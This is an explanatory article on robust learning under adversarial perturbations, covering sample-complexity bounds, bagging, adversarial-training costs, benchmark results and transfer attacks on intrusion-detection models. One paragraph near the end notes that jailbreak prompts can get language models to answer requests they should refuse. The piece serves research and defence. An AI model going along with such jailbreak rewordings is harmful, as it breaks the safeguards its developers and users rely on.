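No learner can improve on these rates for all perturbation maps at once, because robust learning with U(x) = {x} is ordinary learning. For ordinary learning, the optimal sample sizes are of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting, as Zou (2026) recounts in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*. The first-order bound matches a lower bound that Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi published in 1996. Nobody knew whether any ordinary learner could reach it until August 2026, when Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy constructed one in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*. Hanneke and Shaeiri use a lemma from that work to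 choose the threshold, and they extended the bound to robust learning within about a month.

However, the learners that reach these rates are very different. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), ordinary ERM reaches the optimal agnostic rate, a result that goes back to Talagrand's 1994 work. When there is no attacker, one call to a proper learner is enough because uniform convergence holds. Under an attack, a proper learner may fail at every sample size, and the optimal rate requires the vote.

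### What "no additional statistical cost" means

The claim is that, for a given d, two worst-case sample sizes differ by at most a constant factor: the one ordinary learning needs on the hardest distribution, and the one robust learning needs on the hardest distribution under the hardest attack.

On a single distribution they can differ greatly. For example, suppose an attacker can turn both Aᵢ and Bᵢ into zᵢ in each of 1,000 triples from the 2022 examples. For each triple, a coin toss decides whether Aᵢ or Bᵢ occurs in the data, and the data are uniform over the 1,000 selected inputs.

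Ordinary learning needs no examples here, because every classifier in H labels each Aᵢ +1 and each Bᵢ −1. A robust learner must determine which input of each pair occurs. After 500 examples, it has no information about at least 500 triples and mislabels zᵢ with probability 1/2 in each of them, so its expected robust risk is at least 25%.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because H can label the 1,000 points zᵢ in every possible way, so there are other distributions on which it is just as hard to learn without an attacker. If the clean inputs are the zᵢ themselves, with labels chosen by coin tosses, an ordinary learner with 500 examples also has an expected error of at least 25%. The attack makes an easy distribution hard, but no harder than the hardest distribution for H without an attacker. The theorem is compatible for the same reason with the Gaussian data of Schmidt and co-authors,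 for which robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning.

The worst case over attacks can also mislead by overstating how much data is needed. For some attacks, the dimension D of the pair (H, U) is far below d, and the optimal learner for that pair needs much less data than the new bound allows.

The theorem also compares only the excess error over the best classifier in H. Suppose the lowest ordinary error in H is 2% and the lowest robust risk is 40%. The ordinary learner's error then approaches 2% and the robust learner's risk approaches 40%, at similar rates. More data can't close this gap. That would take a weaker attack or a richer class, which may have a larger d.

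The claim covers only the number of examples, up to constant factors. It allows improper output and doesn't count computation. The full score averages over all subsets of every prefix, and a prefix of 3,000 examples has 2³⁰⁰⁰ subsets. Random subsets can approximate the score to within τ at every point, using on the order of d\*/τ² RERM calls plus a term for the failure probability. Montasser's lower bound shows that some classes require at least d\* RERM calls, even in the realizable setting.

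### A proper version for some classes

A proper learner can use binomial bagging if H contains a classifier that is close enough to the vote. The projection number k_p measures how close H can get. It is the smallest integer k ≥ 2 such that, for every finite collection of classifiers from H (repeats allowed), some classifier in H agrees with the collection's majority vote at every point where fewer than a fraction 1/k of the collection disagrees with that vote.

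For thresholds, k_p = 2, because the majority vote of any thresholds is itself a threshold. For intervals, k_p = 3 if we count the empty interval as a member. The value 2 fails for the intervals [0, 10], [0, 1] and [9, 10], because their majority vote is not an interval. The value 3 works because if more than two thirds of a collection of intervals contain a point a, and more than two thirds contain a point c, then more than one third contain both points and everything between them. Fewer than two thirds of the intervals therefore label any point between a and c as −1, so a single interval can satisfy all the requirements.

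The proper learner replaces each vote with such a member of H. If this member errs at an alteration of a held-out example, at least a fraction 1/k_p of the voters must err there. Otherwise the majority would be right by a wide margin, and the member would agree with it. The counting proof works for any fraction τ in place of one half, and gives

2^(τq/4) ≤ (4/τ)·(eq/d)^d.

With τ = 1/k_p, the number of leave-one-out mistakes is at most of order k_p·d·log k_p. The learner then draws about log(1/δ) of the classifiers from different prefixes and keeps the one with the fewest robust errors on held-out data. In the realizable setting it needs a sample of order

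(k_p·d·log k_p + log(1/δ))/ε.

In 2020, Bousquet and co-authors proved the best earlier bound of this kind, which was for ordinary learning and had k_p² in place of k_p. For intervals and thresholds, the new bound guarantees proper robust learning under any attack with a constant factor more data.

For the class from the 2019 impossibility theorem, k_p must be infinite, or the bound would contradict the theorem. It is also infinite for bounded halfspaces. On a sphere around the origin with a radius slightly larger than the distance permitted for their boundaries, many of these classifiers can each label a different tiny cap +1. Their majority vote labels the whole sphere −1, which no bounded halfspace does.

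Without the limit on the boundary, k_p is at most p + 2 for halfspaces on any finite set of inputs, such as digital images. Suppose fewer than a fraction 1/(p + 2) of the voters disagree with the majority at each input. Then for any p + 2 inputs, at least one voter agrees with the majority on all of them. By Kirchberger's theorem, some halfspace separates two finite sets of points if, for every p + 2 of the points, some halfspace separates those. One halfspace therefore agrees with the majority on every input. But with p = 3,072, the product k_p·d·log k_p is about 76 million, while for attacks within a norm ball, a single RERM call needs only a sample proportional to p + 1. The projection result is therefore most useful for classes with a small k_p and attacks under which RERM can fail.

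### Follow-up work since September 2026

Zou's November 2026 paper studies partial classes, whose classifiers may be undefined at some inputs and count as wrong there. Ordinary ERM can fail for such classes, just as RERM can fail under an attack. Zou constructs a learner that needs only on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, again using a leave-one-out argument and a learned threshold.

The 2022 method of Attias, Hanneke and Mansour for robust learning from unlabeled data starts by learning a partial class of VC dimension dᵤ. In the realizable setting, an optimal learner for partial classes needs only about (dᵤ + log(1/δ))/ε labels for this step. In the agnostic step that follows, OPT is at most ε/3, so by the first-order bound, about (d + log(1/δ))/ε unlabeled inputs are enough. The general agnostic rate has ε² in the denominator instead of ε.

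*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) applies Montasser's proof to models that generate text one token at a time. The learner sees complete sequences of T tokens and has to reproduce the whole sequence for each new prompt, where a single wrong token counts as a failure. The T steps correspond to the alterations in U(x), because the predictor can err at each one. With two possible tokens, bagging needs a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, regardless of T. For some classes, a single predictor that fits all the training sequences needs a sample larger by a factor of log T.

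Their vote needs only about log(T/δ) predictors, because it has to be right at just T points per example. The same calculation works for an attacker with at most k possible alterations per input. With k = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, it gives 18 RERM calls, even for a class with d = 10 and d\* = 2,047. Montasser's lower bound still holds, because its construction gives the attacker far more alterations.

Altabaa and colleagues also show how to replace the vote with a single member of the class. The learner uses the vote to label about m·log(mT) new prompts, then fits one predictor to the results. This requires no more labeled data and keeps the error within a constant factor of the original bound. A similar step can work for robust learning when k is finite, but not for every perturbation map, because the 2019 proof that proper learners can fail also covers learners with unlabeled data.

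## Cost and robust accuracy compared with adversarial training

Bagging needs at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning, but it requires many robust training runs instead of one. The table compares the main learners in the realizable setting, omitting constant factors and, for the 2019 learner, logarithmic factors.

| Learner | Robust training runs | Examples needed | Parallel runs? | Classifiers evaluated per prediction | Guarantee, with probability 1 − δ |
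|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RERM run, which adversarial training approximates | 1 | (v·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε | Only one run | 1 | Robust risk ≤ ε if the robust loss class has finite VC dimension v |
| 2019 compression learner | m^d | (d·d\* + log(1/δ))/ε | Yes, but the boosting afterwards is sequential | d\* | Robust risk ≤ ε for every class of finite d and every U |
| Bootstrap bagging | d\* + log(1/δ) | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | Yes | d\* + log(1/δ) | The same |
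| Sparse binomial bagging | m·(d\* + log(2m/δ)) | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | Yes | m·(d\* + log(2m/δ)) | The same |

Sparse binomial bagging is the version of Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner that draws random subsets instead of using all of them. The factor m appears because the learner builds a separate vote for each of about 3m/4 prefixes of the sample. Someone who needs only a low expected robust risk can skip the prefixes and draw about d\* + log(1/η) subsets of the whole sample, where η is the permitted chance of a poor approximation.

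### The number of runs for halfspaces

For halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, d\* = d, so the number of bagging runs grows linearly with d. If m = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and all constants are 1, bootstrap bagging takes 15 runs for d = 10 and 105 for d = 100. Sparse binomial bagging with all its prefixes takes about 184,000 and 859,000 runs, respectively. The 2019 learner would need 10⁴⁰ runs even for d = 10.

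Under norm-ball attacks, a single RERM run generalizes for halfspaces, so none of these votes are necessary. Bagging helps with attacks for which RERM can fail, such as the scattered perturbation sets on which every proper learner for bounded halfspaces fails.

Each run is also smaller than a normal one. A bootstrap sample in Montasser's learner has on average 62.5% as many draws as there are training examples, and because some draws repeat, it contains only about 40% of the distinct examples. If training time is proportional to the number of draws, 15 runs take as long as 9.4 full ones. But each voter then learns from only about 4,000 of the 10,000 examples, which would make it less accurate in practice. The theorem's constants allow for this.

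### The cost of one robust training run

Each of these runs takes more compute than ordinary training because of the inner search for attacks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that training with the usual 10-step attack takes nine times as much compute.

A rough count explains this number. Passing an image through a network takes one unit of work. Computing gradients takes about two more, one for the gradients with respect to each layer's inputs and one for those with respect to the weights, so an ordinary training step takes three units. An attack step doesn't need the weight gradients, so it takes two, and ten attack steps followed by a training step take 23. The TRADES loss, which Bartoldson and colleagues use, also processes the clean image, which brings the total to about 26 units, or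 8.7 times the work of an ordinary step.

So the 15 bagging runs in the example would take as much compute as about 84 ordinary full-size training runs. The vote also makes every prediction take 15 times as much compute.

An attack with a single gradient step would reduce the computation needed for adversarial training to less than twice that of ordinary training. However, such training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) shows this happening in the ninth pass over the data, in a run with a permitted change of 16 per pixel value. Lin traces the collapse to altered images that fail to mislead the network. Training on them distorts the decision boundary, which produces more such images. Suppressing them can prevent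 the collapse.

Low-compute training of this kind would be risky for bagging, because the theorems assume that each voter is correct on all alterations of its own training examples.

### What the bound says about 50,000 images

Binomial bagging has the smallest published constant of these methods. The expected robust risk of its full vote is at most 60d/(m + 1) after training on m examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so this bound is below 100% only if d is at most 833.

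Even a small network exceeds that. Consider a fully connected network with ReLU units. Two such units can pass a number t through a layer unchanged, because max(t, 0) − max(−t, 0) = t. With at least two units in every hidden layer, the network can therefore reproduce every linear classifier on its inputs. On the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, linear classifiers have VC dimension 3,073. The network's VC dimension is at least as large, so for a two-class task such as telling animals from vehicles the bound is at best

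60 · 3,073 / 50,001 ≈ 3.69.

An upper bound of 369% on the robust risk guarantees nothing, because the risk can't exceed 100%. Lowering the bound to 5% would require at least 3.7 million images.

A better constant wouldn't change this conclusion. Hanneke and Shaeiri chose 60 so that the inequality in their proof holds for every d. For d in the thousands, the same inequality gives about 33d leave-one-out mistakes. The proof counts subsets whose classifier errs on at least a fifth of the witnesses, and raising this cutoff to nearly a quarter reduces the constant to about 25, which still leaves the bound above 150%. 3,073 is also only a lower limit on d, since a network can compute far more than linear classifiers.

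The number of training runs is also a problem. The dual VC dimension of this network is at least 3,072, because 3,072 hyperplanes, one for each coordinate, divide the input space into regions with every possible pattern of answers. With constants set to 1, bootstrap bagging would train about 3,077 networks, which would take as much computation as about 17,000 ordinary training runs. Using the number of possible alterations of each image, k, instead of the dual VC dimension doesn't help, because ln k is about 8,700 for CIFAR-10.

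Practitioners don't need such a bound to evaluate a trained network, because they test it on held-out images. If the network was chosen without looking at the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, and the test attack finds every witness, the robust risk measured on those images is within 1.6 percentage points of the true robust risk with probability 99%.

### How adversarial training generalizes

Montasser cites Schmidt and co-authors (2018) for the gap between the low robust training error of adversarially trained networks and their high robust risk.

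A calculation with Gaussian data, which the theorem on sample sizes also uses, shows why robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. Suppose an input has 150,000 numbers, each equal to the label times a hidden sign of ±1, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10. The learner uses the average of yᵢxᵢ over its examples as the weights of a linear classifier, and the attacker can shift every number by 0.5.

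| Training examples | Average size of a weight | Ordinary error | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.006% | about 100% |
| 16 | 2.2 | almost 0 | 86% |
| 30 | 1.7 | almost 0 | 0.1% |

With one example, the weights are mostly noise. In an ordinary test, the noise in different coordinates largely cancels, and the weak signals from 150,000 coordinates add up. The attacker prevents this cancellation by shifting every coordinate against the sign of its weight. The shift reduces the score by 0.5 × 8.0 = 4 per coordinate on average, while the signal contributes only 1. More examples shrink the noise in the weights until the signal is stronger than the attack.

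This covers one simple learner, whereas Schmidt and co-authors proved a gap for all learners. It also shows that a worst-case bound can greatly overestimate how many examples are needed for a favourable distribution. For these halfspaces d is 150,000, so the bounds for both ordinary and robust learning require at least hundreds of thousands of examples, but here 1 is enough for ordinary learning and 30 for robust learning.

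In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter documented robust overfitting. Lin attributes it to over-memorization of particular training patterns and finds the same behaviour in ordinary and catastrophic overfitting. This account is compatible with the explanation based on stability.

For early results on a common scale, one can use RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. In late 2020 it gave these accuracies on CIFAR-10, with a permitted change of 8 per pixel value:

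| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Rice, Wong and Kolter | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Best entry, with extra data | 91.10% | 65.87% |

Preventing overfitting accounts for only part of the nine-point difference between Mądry's network and that of Rice and co-authors, since the newer network is also twice as wide.

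### The best robust accuracy so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The newest robust models date from 2024. The next table shows the most robust model for each task and the best accuracy of any ordinary model on clean images.

| Task and permitted change | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
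| CIFAR-10, 8 per pixel value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 per pixel value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4 per pixel value | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

For the Euclidean attack, pixel values run from 0 to 1. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small images, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

The robust error on CIFAR-10 is 24.7%. The network misclassifies 6.4% of the images without any attack and another 18.3% only after an attacker alters them. On ImageNet, errors on unaltered images make up most of the robust error, 21.2 of 37.9 percentage points.

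Adversarial training causes some of the clean errors, and the robust learning theorems don't cover this loss of accuracy. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is more reliable, because more than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons use an architecture that is only similar.

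Robust accuracy on ImageNet has risen considerably. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports 41.78% for its own model, compared with 38.14% for the leading model of the time. Changes to the training recipe alone raised the model's robust accuracy by 12.42 points over the standard recipe. The most important change was using less data augmentation, that is, fewer random changes to the training images. Nearly all the ImageNet models in Bunzel's survey use no extra data.

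Sources differ slightly on which CIFAR-10 model leads. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first, at about 74% accuracy. The model with 75.28% in Bunzel's survey has the same architecture and uses MeanSparse, a modification applied after training.

### What extra data and compute contributed

Extra data have made a large difference to robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Two networks of the same architecture, both from October 2020, reached 65.87% with additional images and 57.14% without. Later projects replaced the additional images with up to 50 million synthetic ones from image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues then used 300 million synthetic images, or 6,000 for every real training image, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best network, which raised the record by about three points.

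To find out what more scale would bring, they trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million images and fitted the formula

loss = A/(number of weights)^a + B/(number of images)^b + E.

B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images, so the formula can also predict the result of training on perfect ones. With one of the best generators tested, the best way to use 100 times more compute is to make the network about 13 times larger and train on 7 times as many images. With the worst generator, the network should be 29 times larger and the number of images only 3.5 times higher, because adding poor images helps less.

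The fitted curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data, which would keep 25,000 fast GPUs busy for 3,000 years. Training 3,077 networks for bagging, at 10²¹ operations each, would take the same GPUs only about three and a half days.

But it isn't clear that bagging would help at this scale. The theorems bound the excess risk that comes from having too few examples. In the runs behind the scaling law, the network trained on nearly every image only once, so its loss on each new batch was close to its true loss on images from the same generator. It could hardly overfit to particular images, yet its robust accuracy was still far below 90%. The remaining errors must come largely from the limits of the networks and the optimizer, and from differences between synthetic and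 real images. Voting might reduce these errors too, but no theorem about sample size guarantees it. The case for bagging is clearer when only the 50,000 real images are available.

One can't simply set m = 300 million in the bound, because the guarantee would then apply to the generator's images rather than real ones, and the generator itself had to learn what real images look like.

### Votes of robustly trained models

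Combining several robust networks doesn't automatically help. Suppose three networks each have a robust risk of one third. If no two of them ever err at the same altered image, their majority vote makes no robust errors. But if some two of them err at the same altered image for half of the inputs, the vote has a robust risk of one half. The benefit of voting therefore depends on how often the networks' errors coincide. Montasser's theorem limits this frequency for exact RERM solutions in the realizable setting, but networks from ordinary adversarial training have no such guarantee.

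The 2020 leaderboard contains one vote-like model, an ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks with self-supervised pre-training (an initial phase that needs no labels). It reached 51.56% accuracy against AutoAttack, while a single adversarially trained ResNet-50 from another project reached 49.25%. The ensemble scored 2.3 points higher but used three times the computation per prediction, and even that small difference may be due to the pre-training. One larger network, by Rice and co-authors, did better than the ensemble.

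A more recent experiment tested programs for network intrusion detection, which have to tell malicious internet traffic from normal traffic. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) attacked a small neural network with eight methods and then tried the altered records on fifteen detection models. This tests whether models share witnesses, and they often did. On average, the models detected 87% of malicious records, but 67% when the test included altered records.

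As a defence, Alatawi trained an ensemble of boosted decision trees on about 820,000 altered records, with "adversarial" as a third label besides "normal" and "attack". The average success rate of the attacks fell from 41% to 3%. This result says very little about bagging deep networks, for several reasons:

- Boosted trees build on each other's errors, whereas bagging trains each voter separately with RERM.
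- The altered test records came from the same eight attack methods, aimed at the same neural network, as the training ones. No attacker searched for weaknesses of the ensemble itself.
- Without any defence, boosted trees of this type already had the lowest attack success rate of the fifteen models, so the choice of model may explain part of the improvement.
- The attacks changed numerical summaries of the traffic, and Alatawi doesn't claim that an attacker could produce matching network packets.

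Alatawi presents the result as empirical, without a general guarantee, and reports that earlier work on voting ensembles for intrusion detection had mixed results.

Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether votes inspired by binomial bagging could improve the robust accuracy of deep networks or reduce robust overfitting. They leave this question to future work.

A convincing test would compare the vote with a single network that gets the whole training set and the same total compute. Bartoldson and colleagues show how much a single network can gain from more compute, so a comparison with just one of the voters would overstate the benefit of voting. The attack would also have to target the whole vote. A majority vote has no useful slope for gradient descent, so the attacker could follow the average loss of the voters instead, which takes more compute as the number of voters grows. Even with one network,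 each attack in the experiments in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* takes dozens of passes through the network, so they use only a quarter of the test images. The test should also report how many voters err together at the worst alteration of each image, because the proofs bound this number.

### Inexact training and missed witnesses

The agnostic analysis of binomial bagging tolerates some excess training error, but applying it requires knowing how large that excess is. In adversarial training the excess is unknown, because the inner search may miss perturbations that the model misclassifies.

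A stronger attack gives some idea of how many witnesses a weaker one misses. For CIFAR-10 networks of this type, accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack is typically about one percentage point higher than against AutoAttack. The difference can be much greater for other defences. The 2020 leaderboard lists four with a clean accuracy of at least 89% and a robust accuracy below 2%. Because any of these attacks can miss witnesses, all the robust accuracies above are upper limits.

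### Specifying what the attacker may do

Every learner in the table needs access to U, at least around the training examples, and a learner trained against one attack can be vulnerable to another.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, considered 21 attacks, including changes of limited size to each pixel, blur, fog, snow and JPEG artefacts. They started with a network that was already robust to small pixel changes and trained it for three more epochs against one attack at a time. Training against most of the visual distortions made the network less robust to small pixel changes, but training against small pixel changes usually helped against the distortions. Over all the combinations they measured, the losses in robust accuracy outweighed the gains.

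In the theory, U(x) can contain the results of all 21 attacks without changing the bound on the excess risk. However, the lowest robust risk in H can only rise, and robustness to some attacks reduces robustness to others. The inner search also has to cover all of U(x), so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of attacks. Wang and colleagues instead choose one attack per training step, based on how much each has recently helped or harmed robustness to the others. This reduces the computation but moves training further from RERM.

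U can also be too large. The theory assumes that every point in U(x) has the same correct label as x. In a small study with human participants, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that this is false for roughly 10% of the CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack produces against their best network. These images change each pixel value by no more than the permitted 8, yet people no longer see the original object in them. A learner that gives such an image its original label counts as robust even though it is wrong by human judgement. The scaling curve also levels off at an error rate of about 10%.

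For language models, even an approximate U is hard to write down. Some attacks are prompts that get a model to answer a request it should refuse. U(x) would have to contain every rewording, translation or disguise of the request that keeps its meaning, and no distance between strings of text picks out that set. Training on prompts that an attack program finds gives a guarantee against that program only.

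### Robust risk and certificates for single inputs

A low robust risk does not certify any single input, such as one medical image, but checking the networks in a majority vote separately can sometimes certify the vote at that input. If a verifier proves for more than half of the networks that they give the same label on all of U(x), the vote gives that label there too. With 15 networks, this takes at least 8 successful proofs per input, instead of one for a single network. The method can also fail when the vote is robust. For example, if each of three networks errs at a different point of U(x), none of them has a certificate, although their majority is right everywhere in U(x).
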